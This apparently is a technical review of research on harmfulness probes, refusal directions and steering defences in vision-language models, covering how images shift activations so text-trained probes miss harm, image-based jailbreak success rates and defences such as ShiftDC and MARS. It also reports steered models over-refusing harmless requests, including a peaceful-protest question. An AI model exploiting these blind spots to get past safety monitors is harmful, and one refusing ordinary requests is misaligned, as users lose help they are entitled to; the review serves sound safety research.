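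The team probed the same model that had written the captions. The text probes worked, so the captions evidently conveyed the harm, and the model could extract it from the image when asked to describe it. But when the model received the original question, the last token didn't represent the harm in a form that a linear probe could detect well.

The safe and harmful requests came from different collections, so the 90% may partly reflect differences in style. Tsatsos found that a classifier using only the words of typed prompts reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. But differences between the collections should also have helped the image-trained probes, which makes their 65% more surprising.

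### What the shift does to the score

A shift *m* changes the score by w·m, so only the part that lies along *w* matters. Suppose activations had three entries, with w = (2, 0, −1) and m = (−1, 5, 2). Then w·m = −2 + 0 − 2 = −4. The largest change, 5, has no effect because its weight in *w* is 0. So we can't tell from a plot that shows image and text activations far apart how badly a probe will do. Zou and colleagues found the two clearly separated, as Liu, Shang and colleagues had in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, but only the probe results show that the shift matters for detection.

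The shift can be split into an average *m̄* and a remainder *eᵢ* that differs between requests. If request *i* scores *sᵢ* with a caption, its score with the image is

s′ᵢ = sᵢ + w·m̄ + w·eᵢ

Only the remainder can change the order of the requests. The table shows eight requests under two kinds of shift, each of which lowers the scores by 4 on average.

| | Harmful scores | Safe scores | AUROC | Right at threshold 0 | Right at the best threshold |
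|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −5, −4, −3, −2 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Image, constant offset | −2, −1, 0, 1 | −9, −8, −7, −6 | 1 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Image, overlapping classes | −6, −4, −3, −1 | −7, −5, −3.5, −2.5 | 0.625 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

If adding an image lowers every score by 4, moving the threshold from 0 to −4 fully restores the probe's accuracy. In the other case, the image lowers harmful scores by 7 on average and safe scores by 1, so the two classes overlap. Subtracting the average shift of −4 would raise every score by 4, but the classes would still overlap because the order of the scores wouldn't change.

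### An offset and an overlap

The results look like a mixture of the two cases, with the overlap causing most of the drop in recall. For a rough check, we assume that the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the text probe misclassified 10% of each class before images were added. A constant offset that cut false alarms from 10% to 5% would then reduce recall from 90% to about 82%, but recall was actually 30%. Under these assumptions, adding images moved scores towards the safe side by about 1.8 standard deviations for harmful requests and only 0.4 for safe ones.

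Under the same assumptions, the AUROC would be about 0.79 with images, down from 0.965 with text. The best threshold would classify around 71% of image requests correctly, which is better than 60% but still far below the text result. These estimates are rough, as 71% is also higher than the 65% that image-trained probes reached.

Some of the movement may occur because a picture conveys the bomb less clearly than a caption that names it, rather than because the input is an image.

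In newer models too, resetting a probe's threshold can correct its false-alarm rate and hide the fact that it has become worse at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on one image-and-text benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions, using Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. In one direction, thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms gave 55 to 79.5%. Resetting the thresholds using harmless examples from the second benchmark brought false alarms back to between 4 and 5%.

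But the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.67, and the probes caught 6 to 14% of harmful requests. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, they caught at most 15%, while probes trained on the second benchmark caught at least 34%. All of these probes were trained on images, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from text. It does show that a correct false-alarm rate doesn't mean a probe still detects harm.

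### Blank images and successful attacks

Zou and colleagues added a blank image to the harmful text requests to test whether an image matters regardless of its content. They kept the captions, so the prompts lost no harmful words. The activations still moved towards the safe side, and some attacks succeeded. At least part of the shift therefore seems to come from the presence of an image.

The team also compared the average shifts for successful and failed attacks. They defined a safety direction *s* as the mean for safe text requests minus the mean for harmful ones, then measured its cosine similarity with each average shift. The similarity was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. The blank images and the full harmful set also fitted the pattern, with attacks succeeding more often when the similarity was greater.

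This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on only four groups per model, two of which have success rates of 100% and 0% by definition. The direction *s* also contrasts requests the model tends to answer with requests it tends to refuse, at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that text models represent refusal. The larger shift in successful attacks may therefore partly reflect that the model is about to answer, and not only how it represents the request's harmfulness.

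Blank images have had mixed effects on refusal in later tests. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one to a harmful typed prompt raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B by about 28% on the HADES benchmark. Among the ten newer models that Li and colleagues examined for safety neurons, a blank image lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 90.7 to 85.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.2 to 71.8% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. But it raised refusal from 85.6 to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B and from 94.5 to 98.2% in Gemma-4-31B. The other six models changed by less than two points.

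A blank image can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a white canvas to 100 harmless prompts that sound risky. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longer input doesn't seem to be the cause. In Qwen3-VL-8B, canvases raised refusals from 54% to between 73% and 86%, while padding the text with about as many tokens as the canvas uses never raised them above 54%.

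These newer results are about how models behave, not what a probe would detect. But they give reason to doubt that every model shifts towards the safe side as LLaVA does, and some newer models shift the other way.

### ShiftDC

ShiftDC, the correction by Zou and colleagues, is short for activation shift disentanglement and calibration. For each request with an image, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a caption for the image.
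2. It processes the request once with the image and once with the caption, giving two last-token activations.
3. The difference between them is the shift, *m*.
4. ShiftDC finds the part of *m* that lies along the safety direction *s* and subtracts it.

The corrected activation is

ĥ = h_image − (m·s / ‖s‖²) s

The rest of the shift remains, which preserves most of the information from the picture. The safety direction comes from a few hundred text examples, and the model needs no further training.

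Taking the dot product of both sides with *s* shows what the correction does. Since m = h_image − h_caption, the result is

ĥ·s = h_image·s − m·s = h_caption·s

After ShiftDC, the corrected activation has exactly the same component along the safety direction *s* as the caption activation. Suppose a probe's weights point directly away from *s*, towards harm, and it scores a request at 3 with the caption and −4 with the image. It will score the request at 3 after ShiftDC, because the correction copies the harm signal from the caption activation rather than uncovering one in the image activation.

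Anyone who only wants to detect harm could therefore run such a probe on the caption and skip the correction. The caption also limits what the method can catch. If the caption mentions the lock but not the picks, the corrected score won't reflect the picks, even if the original image activation contained some sign of them.

The attack results fit this account. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, averaged over all 13 topics. The middle column shows results for ECSO, an earlier method that Zou and colleagues simplified to always replace the image with a caption.

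| Image | No defence | Caption replaces image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Harmful words | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| Picture with words | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |

ShiftDC did only a little better than replacing the image with a caption. Its main advantage was that the model could still use the image. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, LLaVA scored 30.5 without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with captions alone. Average attack success rates stayed high partly because the model answered nearly all requests for things like financial advice under every defence. When requests about illegal activity were written in an image, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 6.4%.

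The extra work slows short answers substantially. Average response time on MM-SafetyBench rose from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, mostly because the model has to write a caption. Corrections worked best when they started in the middle layers and continued to the end, and worst when they started at the first layer.

The researchers tested whether the correction restored recognition of harm by asking the models whether each request was harmful. Accuracy with images rose to about the same level as with text, and the rate at which the models wrongly called harmless requests harmful rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is a different test from applying the original linear probes.

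The attack rates also depend on a broad definition of refusal. The team counted a response as safe if it contained any expression from a list that included "However", "illegal" and "important to note", so a response that gave full instructions and then warned the user would count as safe.

Wei and colleagues retested ShiftDC on prompts whose typed words were already harmful, using a stricter measure that combined keywords with two judge models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with generated pictures, ShiftDC lowered attack success from 80.6% to 44.3% on MM-SafetyBench, but only from 77.3% to 67.2% on HADES. It also lowered the score on MME, another test of visual ability, by about 10%, a drop that the original tests hadn't shown. The retest suggests that ShiftDC's benefits vary between datasets, though Wei and colleagues were comparing it with a defence of their own.

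### If the typed words are already harmful

Wei and colleagues argue that a model still recognises harm when an image is added, but fails to refuse. They trained linear probes to distinguish benign requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. They used 7,290 harmful image-and-text requests from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 benign ones from LLaVA-Instruct. The probes separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and results were similar for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

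The spread of the activations supports the same view. They varied most along a direction that separated benign requests from harmful ones, and second most along one that separated refused requests from answered ones. Many of the harmful answers also warned that the activity was illegal or dangerous, which would be strange if the model had taken the request as harmless, though these warnings may also be stock phrasing.

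These results are compatible with the 65% from Zou and colleagues because the harm was in different places. Here, the typed prompt stated the harm, and the model could read the words regardless of the image. In the earlier test, the typed question was harmless, and the model had to combine it with the image to find the harm. When a user attaches a photo, typing "how do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" gives a probe much more information than typing "how do I do this?"

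Wei and colleagues object that requests of the second kind are ambiguous. They say a picture can show a bomb but can't easily show fraud, and that rewording the typed prompt may itself weaken refusal. The first point is reasonable, but the second applies less to the probe comparison, which used the same typed question with the picture and with its caption.

Their own near-perfect scores may also have a simpler explanation. The benign requests were everyday questions about photos, so a probe could distinguish them from harmful instructions by wording alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues showed how well this can work by pairing benign and harmful prompts with identical photographs. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B still reached an AUROC of 0.96 when a plain grey canvas replaced the photo. The objection applies less to separating refused from answered requests, because both groups came from the harmful collections.

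Wei and colleagues trained their probes on images and text together and did not test a text-trained probe. Their results show that a probe can still detect harmfulness when an image accompanies harmful words. A text-trained probe would probably do better on these prompts than on ones with harmless wording, but it could still have an offset.

They did find that the image's shift moved answered requests away from refused ones. They defined a jailbreak direction as the average activation of answered harmful requests minus that of refused ones. Adding this direction made the model answer 68 to 80% of the requests it had refused. Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes the part of the image's shift that lies along this direction. It compares the prompt with and without the image, so it needs no caption. In the HADES test, it reduced attack success on LLaVA to 12.2%, compared with 67.2% under ShiftDC.

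### Other tests, old and new

A second direct test gave an even worse result than the first. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. They trained the probes on typed instructions from one group of datasets. When tested on another text set, about 85% of the heads still gave more than 80% accuracy, but on requests with images, accuracy fell to chance for nearly all of them. Swapping the two text sets gave similar results.

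Tsatsos found that a new dataset can reduce a probe's performance even when the modality stays the same, so the check on other text is useful. Here, changing the text alone reduced performance only a little. But the labels in the image set may be wrong. Half of the set was harmful requests from SafeBench, and the other half came from two parts of a dataset called VLGuard. The paper describes one part as containing unsafe queries and the other as containing queries about unsafe images, and it's not clear why either should count as safe. If the labels treated that half as safe, a probe that correctly flagged everything as harmful would score 50%, the same as guessing.

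Direct tests of this kind are few, and both of these used models that are now about three years old. The evidence from newer models is mostly indirect:

- In LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared activations for pairs of requests. Layers that separated harmful from harmless text showed no significant separation when the harm was in the image. This resembles the lost separability in LLaVA, but the method compares whole activations and could miss a signal along one direction.
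- In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) kept the unsafe image and the user's intent the same and changed only the wording. Explicitly harmful words moved the activations strongly towards refusal, compared with harmless wording. The paper measured a refusal axis, so a separate harmfulness signal could have behaved differently.
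- In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues looked for the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, then removed them and counted refusals. With text, removing five directions had nearly the full effect. With images, the effect kept growing up to 50.

The last result may help explain why a text-trained probe could miss much of the harm in images. If the image signal is spread over dozens of directions, the probe can measure only the part that lies along its own direction. But while removing the chosen directions lowered refusals with images by 53 percentage points, removing 50 random directions also lowered them by 25. Some of the measured spread may therefore come from damage to the model, and the result doesn't show how a trained probe would score the same images.

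## Text-derived refusal directions in newer models, and subtracting what all images share

In LLaVA-1.5, adding an image made harmful requests look safer to a text-trained probe. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, seem to report the opposite for three models from 2025: Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. In these models, even the activations for harmless images pointed towards refusal. The researchers largely corrected this by subtracting one average, estimated without harmful images. However, they used their text-derived direction to make models refuse, not to classify requests, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes.

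### Steering images with a direction from text

The direction is a difference of means. D'Incà and colleagues took 100 malicious typed questions and 100 ordinary typed instructions, and kept the malicious ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. The last-token activations of these two groups gave a refusal direction *d*, of length one, at each layer. The researchers then used *d* to change the activations while the model processed an image:

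h_new = h + α (h·d) d

With α = 1, this doubles the activation's component along *d*, which moves the activation further towards refusal or acceptance, whichever it already pointed towards.

The team asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU collection, and counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a direction derived from text prompts transfers to images to some extent. But at the layers where the models refused the most unsafe images, they often refused many safe ones too. Gemma 3, steered at layer 10, refused to caption 96.4% of the safe images. Increasing α mostly raised both kinds of refusal and lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images.

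### What all images share

To find out why, the researchers plotted Gemma 3's activations for safe and unsafe images. Both groups had a large positive component along *d*, so steering pushed both towards refusal. They concluded that all images share a component that happens to point partly in the refusal direction and hides the difference between safe and unsafe ones. They measured that difference with a separation score:

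Sep = mean cos(h, d) over unsafe images − mean cos(h, d) over safe images

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

To estimate the shared component, the team gave each model 128 randomly coloured images with no meaningful content and averaged the last-token activations. Re-centring subtracts this average, μ, from an image's activation. After re-centring, the separation score rose in all three models.

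The effect is easy to see with activations that have only two entries. Let d = (1, 0) and μ = (24, 3).

| Image | Activation | h·d | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | (27, 7) | 27 | 0.97 |
| Safe | (21, 7) | 21 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe, re-centred | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Safe, re-centred | (−3, 4) | −3 | −0.60 |

Re-centring raises the separation score from 0.02 to 1.2. Both images point almost straight towards refusal beforehand, but the safe image points away from it afterwards.

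Re-centring helps a probe less than it seems to. In the third column, the unsafe image scores 6 higher than the safe one both before and after re-centring, because subtracting μ lowers every image's score by the same amount. The cosines move apart because re-centring makes the activations much shorter, and cosine similarity divides by length. For a linear probe, re-centring is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

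The separation score also doesn't account for how much the cosines vary among images in the same class. A difference of 0.1 between the class averages could allow perfect detection if the cosines within each class differ by only 0.01, but very poor detection if they differ by 0.5.

### How MARS works

D'Incà and colleagues built their steering method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), on the re-centred activations. It starts with a one-sided gate:

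s = max(0, (h − μ)·d) d

If an image's activation is no further towards refusal than the average coloured image's, *s* is zero and MARS makes no change. This replaces the earlier rule, which also pushed some activations towards acceptance.

If the gate opens, MARS has to decide how hard to push. It measures the distance *r* from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two averages from typed prompts, one for refused prompts and one for accepted ones. It then gives the push that length, so that the activation stays roughly within the region the text data cover:

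h_new = h + (r / ‖s‖) s = h + r d

In the example, if *r* were 5, the unsafe image would move from 27 to 32 along *d*, and the safe one would stay at 21. Dividing by ‖s‖ cancels the length of *s*, so the activation's distance past zero affects the size of the push only through *r*. The gate acts as a yes-or-no detector that uses a text-derived direction, and the average coloured image sets its threshold.

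The last choice is the layer, which the team made without any labelled images. They gave each layer three scores using new typed prompts:

- how closely a refusal direction from the new prompts matches the original one
- how often the nearer of the two averages gives the right class for a new prompt
- how far harmless prompts lie on the acceptance side of the midpoint between the averages

They put the scores on a common scale, added them and chose the layer with the highest total. This gave layer 26 for Gemma 3, 23 for Qwen3-VL and 25 for InternVL 3.5. Under the simpler steering rule, refusals of unsafe images had peaked at layers 31, 16 and 19, respectively.

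During the answer, MARS steers only the first generated token, which largely determines whether the model goes on to refuse.

### Results on images and video

The main test used 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe ViSU images and added two models, Molmo2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each cell gives the percentages of safe and unsafe images refused, in that order.

| Model | No steering | MARS without re-centring | MARS |
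|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Re-centring mattered most in Molmo2, which otherwise refused nearly everything. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked almost as well as with 128. In four of the five models, it reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe images, as raising the threshold for refusal would. The fifth, Gemma 3, refused more unsafe images after re-centring, possibly because re-centring also changes the distance *r*, and with it the size of the push. Without re-centring, Gemma 3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 26.5% to 17.2%, so the push was probably damaging the model.

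One weakness is that ViSU's safe images are real photographs and its unsafe ones are synthetic. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) built the dataset from captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption to add something like violence, nudity or theft, and a new image was generated from the result. A direction derived from typed prompts can't have learned to recognise synthetic images, so this is a smaller problem than it would be for an image-trained probe. But synthetic images could still happen to lie further along *d*. Testing on real unsafe photographs, which *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses alongside ViSU, would help to check this.

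For comparison, the team tested SASA, a method that trains a safety classifier on activations from multimodal data. It made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe ViSU images but also 71.1% of safe ones. With SASA, Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of unsafe ViSU images, although its refusal rate reached 100% on HADES, a benchmark closer to SASA's training data. Training a detector on images evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work on new ones.

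MARS also raised refusals when harmful images or videos came with harmless-sounding typed requests. The table gives refusal rates before and after.

| Model | HADES (images) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | Video-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.9 → 59.2% | 23.7 → 32.5% | Not tested |
| Molmo2 | 17.2 → 95.8% | 39.8 → 81.3% | 28.8 → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 16.7 → 88.3% | 26.3 → 55.9% | 4.7 → 11.9% |
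| Qwen3-VL | 62.0 → 98.3% | 46.3 → 85.3% | 28.8 → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.3 → 99.5% | 45.2 → 76.9% | 26.2 → 78.2% |

The video results are striking because the method used no labelled video. But these tests included no harmless images or videos, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. One of the team's video examples looks like over-refusal. When asked how to organise public opposition to a political candidate, Qwen3-VL gave ordinary advice without MARS, but with MARS it began by refusing to help with "illegal or harmful activities" and then explained how to hold a peaceful protest.

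Counting refusal phrases can also overstate a model's safety. InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of HADES requests by that measure, but a separate safety model classified only 79.8% of its responses as safe. Unless the safety model was wrong, some responses contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material.

Accuracy on MMMU and MMMU-Pro hardly changed in four models, but in Qwen3.5 it fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to modest over-refusal, yet the same model refused only 0.6% of safe images in the captioning test. Captioning ordinary photographs therefore seems too easy a test of over-refusal.

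### Do images push activations towards safety or refusal?

Zou and colleagues found that images, even blank ones, moved activations towards the safe side, but D'Incà and colleagues found that images point towards refusal. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5 |
| Text used for the direction | Harmful and everyday questions, all with image captions | Malicious questions the model refused, ordinary instructions it answered |
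| Prompt with the image | A question or request about the image | A request for a caption |
| Position | Last token | Last token |
| Quantity measured | Image activation minus caption activation | Image activation alone |

The last row is enough to explain how the two findings can both be true of the same model, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose an unsafe image scores 27 along the refusal direction and its caption scores 35. The image points strongly towards refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues found, but replacing the caption with the image moves the activation 8 units towards safety, as Zou and colleagues found.

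A positive score also doesn't mean that the model is inclined to refuse. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images, even though their scores were positive. Harmless typed prompts may also score positive, if all prompts share a component along *d*.

Results from a larger Qwen3-VL model fit this explanation. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) took a refusal direction from typed prompts and measured its cosine similarity with activations near the end of new prompts. In the late layers, similarity was highest for harmful text and moderate for harmful images. The comparison didn't include ordinary harmless images, so it can't show what all images share.

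It remains possible that images really do shift some newer models towards refusal. How these models behave gives some support for this:

- Li and colleagues attached ordinary photographs to harmful typed prompts. Refusals rose in seven of ten models, by up to 13.7 percentage points, and fell by less than two points in two others.
- In the blank-canvas tests by Zhang and colleagues, refusals rose for harmless prompts that sound risky but not for plainly neutral ones. This is what a small constant shift towards refusal would do, because it would affect only requests already near the threshold.
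- *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) also reports that the effect of a blank image depends closely on the model.

But these are changes in refusal, and the harmfulness signal could have moved differently.

The text used to derive the direction may also matter. Zou and colleagues used captions on both sides of their contrast, so their direction is less likely to reflect whether a prompt describes a picture. D'Incà and colleagues compared malicious questions with general instructions, which may differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Image activations could align with any of those differences.

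Prompts could matter because a model may refuse for reasons other than harm. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) derives a refusal direction entirely from harmless questions that the image can't answer. A coloured rectangle contains little that a model could use to answer, so part of what re-centring subtracts may be a tendency to refuse when information is missing. This is a guess, as neither team tested it.

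Token position probably doesn't explain the difference, since both teams read the last token. Zhao and colleagues found that, in text models, the last token reflects whether the model is about to refuse more than it reflects harmfulness, so neither result necessarily applies to a harmfulness probe that reads a different token.

Measuring both quantities in one older and one newer model, with the same images and captions, would show whether the sign really differs. The closest test is MARS on LLaVA-1.5-13B. That model refused only 33 of the 100 malicious prompts, but the resulting direction still raised refusals of unsafe ViSU images by 28.1 percentage points. This shows that steering can work in an older model, but it doesn't show which way images shift that model.

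### What steering can tell us about a detector

MARS can't change a response unless its gate opens, and even then it adds a refusal only if the push is strong enough and the later layers respond to it by refusing. The increase in refusals is therefore a lower limit on the share of unsafe images the gate detected. In Qwen3-VL, refusals rose from 14.2% to 78.5%, so the gate must have opened for at least 64% of unsafe images. The same reasoning gives at least 25% in Gemma 3.

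The refusal rates don't give a useful upper limit on false alarms, because the gate may have opened for many safe images that the model still captioned. It must have stayed closed for some exam questions, since removing it lowered MMMU-Pro accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

A push that is the same for every image can still produce selective refusals. If unsafe images already bring a model close to refusing and safe ones don't, an equal push will make it refuse mainly the unsafe ones. This may have happened in Qwen3-VL, which without re-centring refused 97.9% of unsafe images and only 14.8% of safe ones. If nearly all of its images pointed towards refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues argue, the gate would have opened for nearly all of them. In that case, the model distinguished unsafe images from safe ones mainly in its later layers, probably using information that lies outside *d*.

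A failure to refuse also doesn't show that the harm went undetected. InternVL 3.5 refused only 11.9% of harmful videos under MARS, but the gate may have opened for many more, with the push toward refusal too weak to work. In speech, Foo and Lee found a direction that separated harmful from benign recordings almost perfectly at a layer where removing it barely affected refusal.

There is a more general reason to expect detection and steering to come apart. Suppose harmful and safe prompts differ on average by 2 in each of two entries of the activation. Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. A good detector should nearly ignore the first entry because it is so noisy, whereas the difference of means, (2, 2), weights both equally. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a range of directions between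 these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes the variation within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means. When λ is close to zero, the weights in the example are proportional to (0.02, 2), so almost all the weight is on the second entry.

They tested how well these directions detected and steered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference of means as the best ones for detection. If the same holds for harmfulness, the direction MARS uses may be better for steering than for detection, and a logistic probe trained on the same text could detect harmfulness better. The probe could also do worse on images if the variation within each class differs between text and images.

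A direction can detect a property perfectly and still fail to produce refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more answers. Another direction did produce refusals but detected invented places only weakly. These questions weren't harmful, and the researchers built their refusal direction from the model's output vocabulary instead of from refused prompts, so the result may not carry over to MARS.

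Researchers could test detection directly, without steering, by scoring each image as (h − μ)·d and reporting the AUROC for unsafe against safe images. They could then set a threshold using typed prompts and coloured images, and report recall and false alarms with and without re-centring. Re-centring wouldn't change the AUROC, but it could change recall and false alarms a lot. The safe images should include synthetic ones, exam questions and harmless pictures with alarming content, such as a locksmith's catalogue. If the AUROC were high, a few coloured images might be enough to adapt an existing text-trained probe, but if it were low, the probe would confuse safe and unsafe images at any threshold.

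## Requests written as text inside an image

Typographic images should be the easiest pictures for a text-trained probe to classify. An image of the sentence "explain how to open my neighbour's front door without a key" contains the same words as the typed request, and models usually interpret such images correctly. When Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures of those words, most models lost little accuracy. But a model can transcribe a sentence correctly and still have different activations from those the typed sentence would produce, so a probe could miss a request even when the model interprets it correctly.

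### From letters to patches

Typed text reaches the language model already divided into tokens. The vision encoder has to recover the words in an image from patches of pixels, by combining strokes into letters and letters into words. Font size matters a lot. If one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, it holds about two letters of a 28-pixel font, but pieces of four or five lines of a 6-pixel font.

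Image encoders pick up written words. *Dyslexify* (2025) pasted the wrong label onto photos from 100 classes and trained linear probes on the summary token of several CLIP models, a family of encoders that many vision-language models use. At the final layer, the probes identified the written word with over 99% accuracy. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that this information follows identifiable pathways from the encoder's early layers. Large overlaid words misled the model 39.1% of the time, and altering those pathways cut this to 2.8%. According to *SCAM* (2025), encoders that use smaller image patches are generally more easily misled by written words, perhaps because they read better. However, choosing one word out of 100 is much easier than reading a whole request.

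### Where the language model reads

Image tokens are very different from typed words when they enter the language model. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a linear probe at the input distinguished image tokens from caption tokens without error. Cosine similarity averaged 0.21 within a modality and 0.02 across modalities. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that the entries in the embedding table nearest to image tokens were mostly unrelated strings, but by the last layer the same positions often predicted words that described the image patch.

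*LatentLens* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Image tokens at early layers resemble text activations from later layers, so comparing the two at the same layer understates their similarity. In one model, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. The similarity also depends on the model's design. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), image tokens moved towards the text region when the model received them as part of the sequence, but stayed apart in two designs that insert image information layer by layer. Both findings are about images in general, not specifically images that contain written requests.

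For written words in particular, Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers where five models read. They took photos that contained text, made copies with the text painted out, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then removed the main directions of this difference, one layer at a time, while the models answered questions about the text. Accuracy fell most at these layers:

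| Model | Layer with the largest effect | Depth | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 50% | 69.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 25% | 44.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 6% | 75.3 points |

A probe at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-4B could therefore come before most of the processing that reads text in the image. But the critical layer varies by task. The same directions had their largest effect at layer 30 on a general reading benchmark and at layer 4 on infographics. The early result for InternVL may also reflect general damage to the model, since removing a direction at layer 2 lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0%. A similar removal in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy on that test by only two points.

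One direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation in these differences at layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B. A single direction can't distinguish thousands of words, so it may mainly indicate that the image contains text. If so, typographic images would share an offset in addition to the one all images share, and a text-trained probe might need a separate threshold for them.

### Reading without the same activations

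A model can transcribe text in an image one word at a time, by finding the patches that contain each word and copying it. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) found attention heads that focus on the part of the image containing the words being copied. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, these heads overlap with the ones that copy typed text. Transcription therefore doesn't require the last token of the prompt, which most probes take as input, to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

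Models' answers suggest that text in an image and typed text lead to different internal states. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of both. They counted only the questions that a model had transcribed with every letter and digit correct. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats for 90.7% of them, Gemma-3-12B for 75.8% and Phi-4 for 14.9%. Weak models often guess, and guesses can change for many reasons, so the lowest figures probably exaggerate the effect of format. But accuracy also fell when the questions were images. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 90.1% on MMLU with text and 85.1% with images it had read correctly.

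A larger difference is that models can do much less work on a question when it is shown as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on typed questions and questions rendered as images. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to typed questions and 32 in response to images. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. It could read the problems, because it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed each image and then solved the transcription as a new typed question. Accuracy on the images rose to 92.7% after the language model was trained to answer them with its own solutions to the typed versions. The image encoder was not changed, so it must already have supplied most of the necessary information.

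A last-token probe in the final layers could react to this difference even though the words are the same, because activations there already reflect how the answer will begin.

Van Sprang and colleagues made the closest comparison of activations. They gave models 1,000 object names as typed words, images of those words and photos of the objects, then averaged each input's activations over its tokens. For every image, they checked whether the typed word with the most similar activations named the same object. Images of words matched typed words better than photos did, and models with better matching also gave more consistent answers. This is encouraging for text-trained probes, but matching depends only on which typed word is nearest. If all the images' activations were shifted by the same amount, the matches could still be correct while a probe's threshold failed. The results for object names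 also may not hold for harmful requests.

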